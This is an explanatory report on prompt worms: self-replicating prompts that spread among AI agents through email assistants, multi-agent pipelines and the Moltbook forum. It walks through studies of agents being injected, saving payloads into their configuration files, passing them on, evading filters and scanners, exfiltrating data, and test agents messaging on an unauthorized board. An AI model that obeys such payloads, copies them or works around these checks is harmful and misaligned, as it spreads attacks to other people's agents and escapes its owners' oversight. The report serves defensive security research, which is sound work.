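Suppose the invented post about tomato seedlings had asked every agent to publish its own post ending with the same request. One agent writes about its owner's roses and adds the request, and an hour later another agent fetches the rose post. The payload has made one hop. The hop would have failed at compliance if the first agent had only replied that this was a nice idea, at copying if it had written about roses but left out the request, and at delivery if it had saved the post to a file on its owner's laptop instead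 of publishing it, at least until the text left the laptop.

A text is equivalent if it would lead the next reader to do the same thing, including passing it on. A German translation of the request could qualify, but a word-for-word copy of the tomato post without its last line would not.

Whether a self-copying prompt reaches other agents depends more on where it appears than on its text. On Moltbook, whatever an agent publishes joins the lists that other agents fetch, whereas the same prompt does not spread in a chat window that one person uses.

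A prompt worm is a self-replicating prompt that keeps spreading with no further action by the attacker. A payload that replicates for only one hop and then disappears isn't a worm.

A popular post can look like it is replicating because it reaches many agents, but none of them copy it, and its reach ends when it drops off the list. A payload containing a request for upvotes comes closer to replication, because each agent that obeys helps keep the post in front of others. But a vote doesn't contain the payload, so there is still only one copy.

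A chain letter contains a request to copy it, but it is a self-replicating prompt only when an agent forwards it solely because of that request. The letter does not count as one when a person chooses to forward it or an owner tells an agent to.

Repeated spam produces many copies, but one operator posts them, not the readers. The posts with fake system tags that flooded Moltbook on January 31 asked readers for upvotes and follows, not reposts, and they stopped when the operator's bursts ended. A worm would have kept appearing under accounts unrelated to the operator.

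### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented a worm for AI email assistants and coined the term "adversarial self-replicating prompt". They called the worm Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread across the internet. The revised version of their paper treats the model as a function G and defines a self-replicating prompt as one that satisfies

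G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

The sign ‖ joins pieces of text, and pre and suf are harmless text before and after. The attacker writes j, wording meant to make the model obey; r, an instruction to copy the input into the output; and m, a harmful task. The model produces p₂, the result of that task, such as a list of private addresses. Since j, r and m come out as they went in, the output can do to the next model what the input did to this one. An ordinary prompt makes a model produce data, while this one makes it produce another prompt. (Cohen and colleagues call p₂ the payload here, although elsewhere in the paper they also use the word for the attacker's instructions.)

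The formula covers compliance and copying but not delivery, because in their system the program around the model, not the model itself, chooses who receives an email.

The worm depends on a common feature of email assistants called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The assistant stores messages in a database, and when it writes something, it looks up the stored messages most similar to the task and adds them to the model's input. An attacker sends one email with the payload, and the victim's assistant stores it. Later a colleague writes to the victim, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background for a reply. The model then copies the payload into the reply, along with private details from the other retrieved emails. The colleague's assistant stores the reply and can then spread the payload in the same way.

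The attacker doesn't have to do anything after sending the first email, but also receives none of the private details. Those go to the victim's own correspondents, so Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as embarrassing people rather than stealing from them.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, tested this on 50 emails from the account of one of the researchers. The models were GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Cohen and colleagues varied how many emails the assistant retrieved and found that the number worked in opposite directions on different steps. The results for Gemini Pro were:

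| Emails retrieved | Chance that they included the payload | Copied the payload and leaked data, if included | New host about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | 10 emails |

An assistant seldom picked up the payload when it retrieved few emails and usually did when it retrieved many, but it went from always following the payload to mostly ignoring it. The drop was smaller for GPT-4, where the payload still worked 30–50% of the time when the model received 15 emails or more. False claims planted on a private copy of Moltbook also lost much of their effect when they were one post among 20.

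The revised version used a larger and less personal collection, 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. The researchers put the payload into each employee's database and had the assistant, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, answer an email, fill out a draft or write a new email from a subject line, 1,000 times each. With 20 retrieved emails, the whole sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking succeeded about 20% of the time for answers and drafts, and less often for new emails.

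Retrieval was the attack's weak point. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the emails in its database, it included a payload that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that opened with greetings only 19.5% of the time. Random selection would have included either payload 70% of the time, so the Enron opening did only slightly better than chance. The results also varied with the software used to measure similarity between emails.

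Models copied the payload very reliably once it was in their input. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in a random order and passed each assistant's output to the next as an email, for 20 hops. They repeated this with 50 orders. The rate of copying and leaking stayed above 90% until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails the model received. With 10 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64%, an average loss of only about 2% per hop.

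But this test assumed retrieval would succeed and gave the model the payload at every hop. It shows that a payload can survive repeated copying, but not that it would make 20 hops through a real company's email.

The stolen data were less accurate than the copies. In a separate test that asked only for email addresses, 26% of the addresses the model listed weren't in the 10 emails it had received. With 100 emails, 37% weren't. Gemini often made up a plausible address from a person's name.

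*Here Comes The AI Worm* calls Morris II "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or a link, but the application must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically. In the revised version of *Here Comes The AI Worm*, the assistant writes drafts and the user sends them. The copied instructions and private data are visible in each draft, so a user who reads it before sending can stop the worm. The researchers note that attackers could hide the instructions but not the leaked data. To avoid releasing a worm, they ran everything on an assistant they had built themselves, so *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats the work as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one is spreading through public email.

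*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the paper, renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one success in five emails, that would take about 100 emails, or 33 to 100 a day, all to different people with the same kind of assistant. Few people send that many, so the conference version may have used a higher success rate or a busier user.

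The researchers also proposed a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that warns the user if the model's output overlaps too much with any email in its input. On the test emails, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless messages. It did less well on Hillary Clinton's published emails, but still separated worms from ordinary mail much better than guessing. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know about it and might have each model reword the payload instead of repeating it. On a forum, agents that quote each other for harmless reasons could also trigger false alarms.

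### Prompt Infection

Morris II travels between assistants that belong to different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) examines several agents working for one user inside a single application. One agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and others then plan, summarize, edit and write the answer. An attacker can usually reach only the agent that reads outside material, so the paper examines whether a payload can spread from that agent to the others, which may have more useful tools.

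The application in this design hands each agent's output to the next, which is enough to deliver the payload. The payload contains instructions for each agent to drop its original task, do whatever its tools allow and repeat the payload in its output. It also includes a note that each agent can add information to. In the data theft scenario, the reading agent passes on the payload, an agent with access to a customer file fills in the note, and an agent that can run code sends the note to the attacker. When the aim is to make the user click a malicious link, the last agent leaves the payload out of its output so that the user sees only the link.

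Lee and Tiwari tested the attack on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 120 user requests and paired them with documents containing payloads for scams, false content or malware, which made 360 cases. For the theft scenario, they invented customer data. They then compared the self-replicating payload with a version that didn't replicate. The non-replicating version told the first agent to say a sentence that was itself an instruction, so the second agent received that instruction but no request to pass anything on.

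Replication helped most when the agents could see little of each other's work. In what the paper calls local messaging, each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, and the non-replicating version had trouble getting past the second agent. Under global messaging, where every agent saw the complete history, the replicating version still did better at scams, false content and malware, by 13.92% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. But for data theft with more than three agents, the non-replicating version did better, by 8.48% on average. The researchers think this was because copying the whole payload at each step gave the agents an extra chance to make a mistake.

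A feed works more like global messaging, because one post already reaches many readers directly. Copying helps a payload on Moltbook more once its original post is no longer visible, since each copy is a new post with its own few minutes on the list of newest posts.

GPT-4o was easier to infect than GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%, and conclude that GPT-4o is better at recognizing an attack. These figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are probably shares of the failures, not of all attacks. When an attack failed on GPT-4o, the model had usually ignored it, whereas GPT-3.5 was more likely to do nothing or garble the payload. A more capable model that does comply is therefore better at passing the prompt on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect copying in the Morris II test fits this.

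### A simulated town

The second experiment in *Prompt Infection* is closer to a forum. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with four exchanges in each conversation. The researchers infected one agent at the start by replacing its instructions directly, so the experiment did not test whether a stranger's text could cause the first infection.

Each agent kept memories and recalled only three at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A model rated the importance from 1 to 10. Left alone, GPT-4o gave the payload an average of 1.94, the agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a sentence asking any model that rated the memory to give it the top score. The average rose to 10.00, and the payload reached every agent:

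| Agents in the town | Turns to full infection | Fewest turns possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 6 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 6 |

For the three larger towns, the paper gives the results only as percentages, apparently of the population, and the turns shown are calculated from them. The last column assumes each agent has one partner per turn, so the number of infected agents can at most double each turn.

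Lee and Tiwari say that the infection became more efficient in larger towns, because the number of turns needed to infect every agent was 47% of the number of agents in the smallest town and 21.4% in the largest. That percentage would fall with town size for anything that grows by doubling. The largest town had five times as many agents as the smallest and took 2.3 times as many turns, and the larger towns were further from the fastest possible spread than the smallest one.

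The more useful result is that the spread depended heavily on memory. One added sentence determined whether the payload infected the whole town or vanished, because it affected whether agents still remembered the payload at their next meeting. Moltbook agents differ because they can pick up a forgotten payload again from the feed.

### Labels on agents' messages

Lee and Tiwari also tested a defence they call LLM Tagging. The application puts the sending agent's name in front of each message, so the receiving model can tell that the text came from another agent and not from the user. They combined this with older techniques that rely on extra wording or symbols in the prompt:

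| Defence | Attack success rate alone | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Marking (a special symbol inserted into text from other agents) | 76% | 0% |
| Instruction defence (a rule never to modify the user's instructions) | Not given | 3% |
| Sandwich (the user's request repeated around other agents' text) | Nearly all attacks | 16% |

Labels alone lowered the success rate by only 5%. The researchers point out that injections in emails still work even though an application can tell a model that a text is an email. The same goes for forums. OpenClaw agents already get something like a label, because every Moltbook post appears under its author's name and OpenClaw puts boundary markers around certain outside material.

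The 0% attack success rate for marking combined with labels may not last, because marking alone also stopped every attack at first. The success rate against marking alone rose to 76% after Lee and Tiwari reformatted the payload to get around the symbol. They wrote their attacks by hand and note that automated methods can defeat defences of this kind. They had full results only for OpenAI's models, although early tests on Claude suggested similar weaknesses.

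### What changed after 2024

The models in both experiments are now old, and the best newer ones seldom follow injected instructions in tests such as Gray Swan's. The 2024 success rates are therefore a poor guide to how an agent running on a leading model would behave today, though some current models still fail nearly every test. The experiments' findings about copying, retrieval and memory depend less on the age of the models.

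Later researchers applied the idea to agents with more tools. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of attacks that use prompt injection as malware, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which a payload stayed in a code repository (the shared folder where programmers keep a project) and spread through it to other AI coding assistants. This avoided the weak point of Morris II, which depended on a similarity search to bring its payload back.

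*AgentWorm* (2026) raises the same weakness and says that earlier attacks made only a single hop and ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the poisoned message. The point about retrieval is fair, but Cohen and colleagues simulated 20 hops. *AgentWorm* is about payloads that stay in an agent's standing instructions.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model but is not a prompt worm. The program runs its own model, studies each computer it reaches and works out how to break in. The researchers tested it on a closed virtual network. The worm attacks machines directly, so it doesn't need a victim's agent to read or obey anything. An owner can stop a prompt worm by changing what an agent reads or may do, but defending against this kind of program requires the usual repairs to vulnerable computers.

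### Three hard cases

Zhang and colleagues found 2,411 identical copies of a token-minting text under 136 account names. It is doubtful that the text spread from agent to agent, although the pattern resembles a worm. The text was certainly delivered, because the posts were public, but nothing indicates that any account posted it because it had read it in someone else's post. It is also doubtful that any agent was complying with the text, which was a line of data recording a token transaction and contained no request to readers.

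The accounts averaged about 18 posts each, which also suggests a scheduled script more than readers passing on something they had seen. But the evidence doesn't show who ran the accounts. Zhang and colleagues looked for duplicate text, accounts active at the same times, numbered names and accounts that replied to themselves. These signs fit one person with 136 accounts. Duplicate text alone would also fit many owners who each told an agent to create tokens because others were doing so, in which case the idea spread among people rather than from agent to agent.

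These posts had an average score of 1.3, so other agents were hardly promoting them. To show replication, a researcher would need to find accounts that fetched the text and then posted it without instructions from their owners. Moltbook's public data don't include what agents fetched.

It is harder to say whether the agents that republished Zenity Labs' posts were spreading a self-copying prompt. During its campaign to get agents to open a link, Zenity Labs noticed other accounts publishing variations of its posts. It gives three examples but no count, and doesn't say whether the variations kept the link.

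The variations were public, so delivery took place again. Copying also took place if a variation kept the link and still encouraged readers to open it, because the new post then had the same effect on the next reader as the old one. If a variation only reused the topic, agents were imitating a successful style, as people on forums do. Zenity Labs had found that posts about agents' own configuration and coordination drew interest, so such imitation would not be surprising.

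Compliance is the hardest condition to judge here. Zenity Labs describes posts that led agents to a link, but doesn't describe any request to republish them. An agent that rewrote such a post may have done so for its own reasons or on its owner's orders. The definition doesn't require an explicit request to copy, unlike the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which includes one as r. A post would therefore qualify if it regularly led its readers to republish it with the link, but three examples are too few to show that this happened regularly.

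All the visits to Zenity Labs' website could have come from agents that read the team's own posts, so they don't show that "influence propagates", as the team concluded from its campaign. If each post had contained a different link, visits through that link long after the post had dropped off the list would have suggested that the post had been copied. Reworded copies are the most likely to get past Moltbook's rule against duplicates and a filter such as the Virtual Donkey.

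The last case had no outside attacker. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents, meant to work in isolation, had exchanged messages in July on a board that nobody had authorized. The messages clearly reached other agents, and some agents may have acted on them, but it is unclear whether any message caused its readers to copy it. Agents with a shared goal can take up each other's suggestions without such a message, so the number of agents involved isn't evidence of a self-replicating prompt.

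## Worms that write themselves into an agent's configuration files

A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so a payload that exists only in one conversation disappears when that conversation ends. But if the agent has saved the payload in its memory or configuration files, the program loads it at every start, alongside the rules the owner wrote.

This return of a payload without anyone sending it again is called persistence. Suppose the invented post about tomato seedlings had included a request that each reader make a note to end all its future posts with the same request. An agent that wrote this into AGENTS.md on Monday would still be following it on Friday, even if Moltbook had deleted the original post.

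### What counts as persistence

A payload can persist without copying itself to other agents. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem* describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a single planted document led an OpenClaw agent to accept commands from an attacker's chat account. The researchers then set up a task that overwrote SOUL.md every two minutes, so the attacker kept control even if someone removed the chat connection. Nothing in the demonstration spread to a second agent. A payload can also spread without being saved, as in Prompt Infection, where it could pass through several agents during a single task.

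Some text stays in an agent's context after the turn in which the agent read it but is never written to a file. For example, a post read during a heartbeat could stay in the transcript of the owner's main session. OpenClaw later changed this, but Zhang and colleagues think the risk remains as long as background reading and the owner's conversation share one context. Such text becomes persistent only if the agent writes it to long-term memory. Even then, a false claim in MEMORY.md is a payload only if it includes an instruction to the agent.

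Agents keep rereading a post that stays at the top of a list for 17 days, but an owner can end the exposure by disconnecting the agent from the site, so the post isn't persistent in this sense either.

Moltbook's own skill also persists, because it has agents add a line to their checklists. According to *Form Without Function*, Moltbook added another file of rules during the study's data collection, so the site's instructions to agents could change after their owners had agreed to join. The owners' consent distinguishes this from an attack, though probably few of them expected the instructions to grow.

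Crustafarianism, a mock religion that appeared on Moltbook within days of the launch, is harder to classify. Mondaq's *What Is OpenClaw, And Why Should You Care?* (2026), a law-firm commentary, reports that to become a "prophet", an agent had to run a script that changed its configuration files. The commentary calls this a harmless self-replicating payload. The script was certainly persistent for any agent that ran it, but it would replicate only if the changed files made the new prophet recruit others, and the commentary gives no evidence of that. Agents may instead have joined after reading the same public invitation.

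Cleaning an agent's configuration files would not stop a worm that runs its own model. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, discuss one that could run on devices such as TV boxes.

### A write, a read and an action

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, reduce a persistent attack to three events in a fixed order:

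W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

W is a write that puts attacker-influenced text into a file f, R is a later read that brings f back into the model's input, and ≺ means "happens before". A is a high-risk action, such as running commands, sending messages to other agents, or changing memory or permissions.

In the tomato example, the agent writes the stranger's text into AGENTS.md on Monday, reads it at the next start, and acts on it in its next post. Any amount of time can pass between these steps. A filter that checks only the current conversation may find nothing suspicious on Friday, because the stranger's text now comes from the agent's own files.

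Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing. Security engineers usually treat reading as a threat to secrecy and writing as a threat to the integrity of data and programs. But a model chooses its next action based on the text it has read, so reading a payload can change what the agent does, while a saved payload is harmless if no model ever reads it.

The argument depends on whether the model itself reads the file. If a simple program checks the file's format and reports only "valid" or "invalid", the payload never reaches the model. Zha and Wang call this an opaque read. If the model opens the same file to summarize it, the read is exposed and the payload can take effect.

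The slogan goes a little too far if it suggests that writes matter less, because a persistent attack needs a write as well as a read and an action. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing, their payload no longer persisted. A one-off theft needs only the read and the action, as when the agent in the tomato example revealed a dentist's appointment.

Zha and Wang also found that agents obeyed payloads more often when the saved text reached the model in the user's message than in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. They attribute this to training that teaches models to treat a user's message as a command, and to the greater weight models give to recent text. They give no rates, only the labels "High" and "Lower". Their program for analyzing source code found 31 places in three agent frameworks where an agent could save text that would later reach the model. The text arrived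 in the user's message in 26 of these and in the system prompt in the other five.

If they are right, a worm is better hidden in a checklist that an agent reads at each heartbeat than in a personality file such as SOUL.md. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, which removes one hiding place, but it still loads its other configuration files.

Infected memory can also undermine an agent's own checks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines a payload that moves between agents through shared documents and stays in their memory files. In one trace, an agent sent a document to an outside service, then compared the returned version with its saved memory. Both contained the attacker's goal, so the agent accepted the returned version. The paper argues that the agent would have rejected the same text if the text had not already been in its memory.

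### AgentWorm

AgentWorm tested the whole sequence on OpenClaw itself. The first version, published in March 2026 as ClawWorm, reported results for one model, and a later version covered five. The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one isolated machine and left the models' safeguards unchanged. Each copy had its own files, and the agents could reach each other only through a simulated group chat like those on Telegram or Discord.

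The researchers infected the first agent directly. They then checked whether a second agent saved the payload in AGENTS.md, whether the payload ran after a restart, and whether the second agent passed it on when another agent joined the chat. A trial succeeded only if all three happened.

The payload could arrive through a web page, a skill or the text of a message. One type collected information about the machine, and another wasted computing resources. The third and last type fetched new instructions from a server the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change them later without infecting the agent again.

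The full sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with 50 trials for each combination of model, route and payload type. The rate was 82% through skills. OpenClaw agents treat an installed skill as trusted instructions, so the payload avoids any scrutiny they might give a stranger's message.

The trial design makes these rates higher than a single encounter would produce. In the first version of the study, each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to four exchanges each. If the larger study kept that rule and the attempts were independent, a 63% success rate per trial would mean about 28% per attempt. The researchers list the number of retries among the choices that might have distorted the rates.

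In the first version, the malicious skills were also installed before the trials began. The high rate for skills therefore probably reflects how an agent behaves once a malicious skill is installed, not how often it would install one from a stranger.

The test counted the payload as passed on if the second agent sent a suitable message, even if the next agent was never infected. Messages that only paraphrased the payload also counted. A separate test followed the payload over several hops.

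### Models, restarts and lost meaning

The researchers report "stark divergences" between models. In the first version, which used only MiniMax M2.5, the full sequence succeeded in 85% of 180 trials. If that model was about as vulnerable in the larger study, the average success rate against the other four was a little under 60%. In 14 of the first 180 trials, the agent declined to change its configuration file, citing caution. So a model's caution prevents some infections, but the researchers found no case in which it removed one.

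They tested this by restarting three infected agents five times each. The payload was still in the file after all 15 restarts and ran after 12 of them. The model didn't follow it the other three times, but it could still run after a later restart. This was a small test of one route and one payload type on a single model.

The researchers also started five chains in which each newly infected agent tried to infect the next, up to a limit of five hops. Three chains reached the limit, and the other two broke after two and three successful hops. Of the 22 attempted hops, 20 succeeded, including all ten attempts at the first two hops.

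The two failures fit a pattern the researchers noticed in the messages. These chains used the direct route, in which each agent wrote the payload out again in its own message. As the models paraphrased it, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the file became vague or disappeared.

This limits worms that travel as ordinary text, but a payload behind a link or inside a skill avoids the problem, because each agent passes on a pointer to the same file. Zha and Wang also ran an automated search for payloads that would keep their effect after being summarized and paraphrased. They report an improvement but publish no figures.

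### A second framework

AgentWorm also tests Nous Research's Hermes Agent, which has similar configuration files and can import an OpenClaw setup. These tests used MiniMax M2.5 and only the skill route. The full sequence succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw.

Two features of Hermes made the attack harder. Hermes scans skills for dangerous patterns during installation, which blocked the original payloads every time. It also loads the full text of a skill only when a conversation calls for it, so a malicious skill might never reach the model. The researchers adapted the payloads to pass the scanner, which then flagged none of them.

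They could not test the web route because Hermes refuses to fetch pages from private network addresses, and the test server presumably had one. This rule protects machines on a local network but wouldn't stop an agent from fetching a malicious page on the public internet.

### Written rules and built-in limits

AgentWorm also tested whether written rules stop the attack, using MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. It tried three sets of rules based on advice that OpenClaw owners had published. The first told the agent to be careful, the second added that outside text is data, not instructions, and the third also told the agent to refuse and report requests to change its own configuration files. The table shows how often the full attack succeeded.

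| Route | No added rules | General caution | Outside text is data | Protect own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Specific rules helped more than general ones, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded against even the best set. Often the model read both the rule and the payload from the same file, gave them equal weight and followed whichever had the more concrete steps. The second set did worse than the first against skills, which the researchers try to explain, but with about 60 trials behind each figure, the difference is only six trials and could be chance.

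OpenClaw enforces its built-in limits outside the model, so they apply whatever the model outputs. The researchers tested a restriction that allowed either harmless commands only or no commands, and a sandbox that kept the agent's file changes in a temporary environment.

| Step | No limits | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the payload | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Payload ran after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
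| Agent passed the payload on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payloads' intended harm but not their spread. OpenClaw agents write files with a separate tool, so the payload still reached AGENTS.md and the agent still sent it to other agents. The researchers call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner would see nothing wrong, but a less restricted agent that received the payload could run it.

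The sandbox stopped all three steps because it discarded the changed AGENTS.md when the session ended. It presumably also discarded any useful lessons the agent had written there, which would make the sandbox inconvenient for a personal assistant. The result applies only to a worm that depends on saving itself. An agent could still read a payload and copy it into a post within the same session, and the AgentWorm tests don't cover that.

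Few owners seem to use either limit. On April 27, 2026, the researchers searched GitHub for OpenClaw settings and found 82 files they could analyze. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to connect to the agent, but a login doesn't help here because the payload arrives in a session the owner has already approved. The sample includes templates as well as working setups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Inconvenience is one likely reason so few owners use the limits. One owner complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and reduced the protection.

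### Zha and Wang's three frameworks

Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they call A, B and C, using their own accounts and isolated machines. Each test began with one message from an account without special permissions. In every framework, an agent saved the payload, read it back at a later heartbeat or interaction, and sent it to another agent through a messaging channel, without anyone having to act after the first message.

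The payload made three hops within each framework and three in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang define hops here as the number of agents infected. If their count includes the agent that read the first message, the payload passed from one infected agent to another only twice per chain.

In one test, an infected agent with few permissions influenced another agent that could run commands. The second agent treated the first agent's message as part of its work and carried out the attacker's instructions with its own permissions. In another test, an infected agent sent its instructions and the contents of its workspace to an outside channel.

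Both models that Zha and Wang tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the payload's instructions 100% of the time. Zha and Wang don't give the number of trials, so the rate could be based on a few trials or hundreds. They also claim that a worm could take over every reachable agent in minutes if heartbeats were frequent, but they report no measured times.

One of their tests helps interpret AgentWorm's sandbox result. In Framework A, the payload persisted but couldn't spread when messaging was disabled, and it could spread but didn't persist when file writing was disabled. Only disabling both abilities stopped both persistence and spread, but that left the agent able to do little useful work. A sandbox that blocks changes to configuration files may therefore still let an agent infect others during a single session. Zha and Wang propose a defence that tracks where text came from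 instead of removing abilities.

The researchers withheld the names and versions of the frameworks, the locations of the vulnerable files, the payloads and the scripts because they were still coordinating with the developers. That was reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out whether OpenClaw was one of the three frameworks. The tests are good evidence that the sequence can work in more than one framework, but they give little basis for estimating how often it does.

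### From a group chat to a public feed

A group chat gives an attacker advantages that a feed doesn't. In AgentWorm, an infected agent addressed a newcomer directly and could reply to its doubts and try again. On Moltbook, an agent may see a post once among dozens of others, and an attacker can continue the conversation in the comments only with agents that reply. But AgentWorm predicts that other messages will dilute a payload in real channels, as other posts diluted the false claims on the private copy of Moltbook.

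The trigger for spreading the payload also differs. AgentWorm's agents passed it on when someone joined the chat, and a feed has no equivalent event. The method Zha and Wang tested fits Moltbook better because it relied on the same kind of heartbeat that brings agents back to the site. Moltbook agents already comment and post during these heartbeats, so a saved payload would only have to change what they write.

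A feed also helps the attacker because nobody may be watching it, whereas a person in a group chat might notice one agent asking another to change its configuration.

It isn't clear that the success rates apply to the models Moltbook agents use. The four models in AgentWorm's defence tests are all open ones, and the two that Zha and Wang used were small and had newer successors by the time of the study. More recent models can be vulnerable too. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, describes self-replicating injections that OpenAI found worked on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In one case, a false warning in a dataset led the model to delete the report it was supposed to produce and copy the attack into a file. The article doesn't say whether the file would load at the agent's next start, so the attack may not have survived a restart. OpenAI had seen these attacks only in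 training environments and now trains its models against them.

Permiso and 10a Labs found posts on Moltbook urging agents to alter SOUL.md or save a stranger's file, so attackers have already tried the first step of such a worm. Neither company showed that an agent complied and then passed the instruction on.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* considers a broader scenario, in which instructions lie dormant in many agents until a trigger makes the agents do damage together. It found no public record of the whole sequence up to August 5, 2026. Smaller infections could still have occurred, and they would be hard to see from outside because the altered files are on owners' machines.

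## What decides whether a payload spreads or dies out

One infected agent may pass a payload to several others or to none. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents each infected agent infects. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases.

### Why 1 is the threshold

Suppose an attacker's post infects ten agents, and each infected agent infects R others on average. If R is 2, those ten infect 20 others, the 20 infect 40, and the tenth round of copying infects 10,240. If R is 0.5, the ten infect five, the five infect two or three, and the chain ends with about 20 infected agents in all. For any R below 1, the expected total is the starting number divided by (1 − R), so an R of 0.9 would turn ten infections into about 100. If R is exactly 1, chance eventually ends the chain.

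R can't stay above 1 forever, because uninfected agents run out. Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value at the start, when almost nobody is infected, and R for its value as it falls from there.

R doesn't measure how many agents a payload reaches or how fast it spreads. An attacker's post can infect 500 agents and still have an R of zero if none of them passes it on, and the owners of those agents may lose more than the victims of a small worm. With an R of 2, new infections may double in half an hour or in a month, depending on how long each hop takes.

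### A reproduction number for a feed

On a feed, R is roughly the product of three quantities:

R = readers per post × share of readers that comply and repost × reposts per infected agent

The number of readers comes from the reach formula (active agents, times the minutes a post stays visible, divided by the minutes between checks). If each infected agent reposts once, R passes 1 when the share that complies and reposts exceeds one divided by the number of readers. For 1,000 active agents, the thresholds are:

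| Minutes visible | Readers, checking every 30 minutes | Share that must repost | Readers, checking every 4 hours | Share that must repost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 3% | 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 167 | 0.6% | 21 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 333 | 0.3% | 42 | 2.4% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has published the share of Moltbook agents that would repost a payload, and the other inputs are uncertain too. The 1,000 must be agents that actually read the feed, and the number of registered accounts doesn't show how many do. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had directed his own agent to register a million of the site's 1.6 million accounts.

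Still, the thresholds are low enough that small differences between models matter. Single attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. If a reposting payload succeeded at the same rates, a post read by 333 agents would cause an average of 0.67 new infections if they ran Opus 5, and die out, but 1.67 if they ran Opus 4.8, and spread.

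The share also depends on the requested action, so a payload with a mild request may spread where a more damaging one would not. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6, whose owner had given it written rules against revealing secrets. None of the emails got it to reveal one. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%, which would put R below 0.17 with 333 readers. But publishing a post is a much milder request than revealing a password, and Zenity Labs got over 1,000 visitors with a harmless link.

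### What the simple product leaves out

Copies of a payload compete with each other for space in the feed. If 1,000 agents each fetch the 15 newest posts every half hour, they make 15,000 reads in total. When the forum publishes 90 posts in that time, each gets about 167 readers. Adding 90 copies cuts that to 83, and adding 900 cuts it to 15. The share of readers that must repost to keep the payload from dying out then rises from 0.6% to 6.6%. By that point ten of every eleven posts are copies, so crowding slows a worm only after it has filled most of the feed.

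By the same arithmetic, how many agents read a post depends on how many posts each agent reads for every one it writes, so a bigger forum is not automatically more dangerous. Ten times as many agents publishing ten times as many posts would leave each post with the same 167 readers.

Repeated posts also reach the same readers. An agent that has saved a payload in its configuration files could post it every half hour, or 48 times a day. Those posts would produce about 8,000 readings, but there are only 1,000 agents, so each would see the payload about eight times. An agent that rejected the first copy is more likely than average to reject the next seven, and an infected agent can't become newly infected.

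*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured how R changes as uninfected agents run out. It simulated three groups of 30 people, each with an OpenClaw personal assistant. The assistants never messaged each other and only read and wrote files at their users' request. The study planted a payload in three files per group and ran each group once with each of four models. Infected assistants sent new files to the attacker's server, which added a clean copy of the payload.

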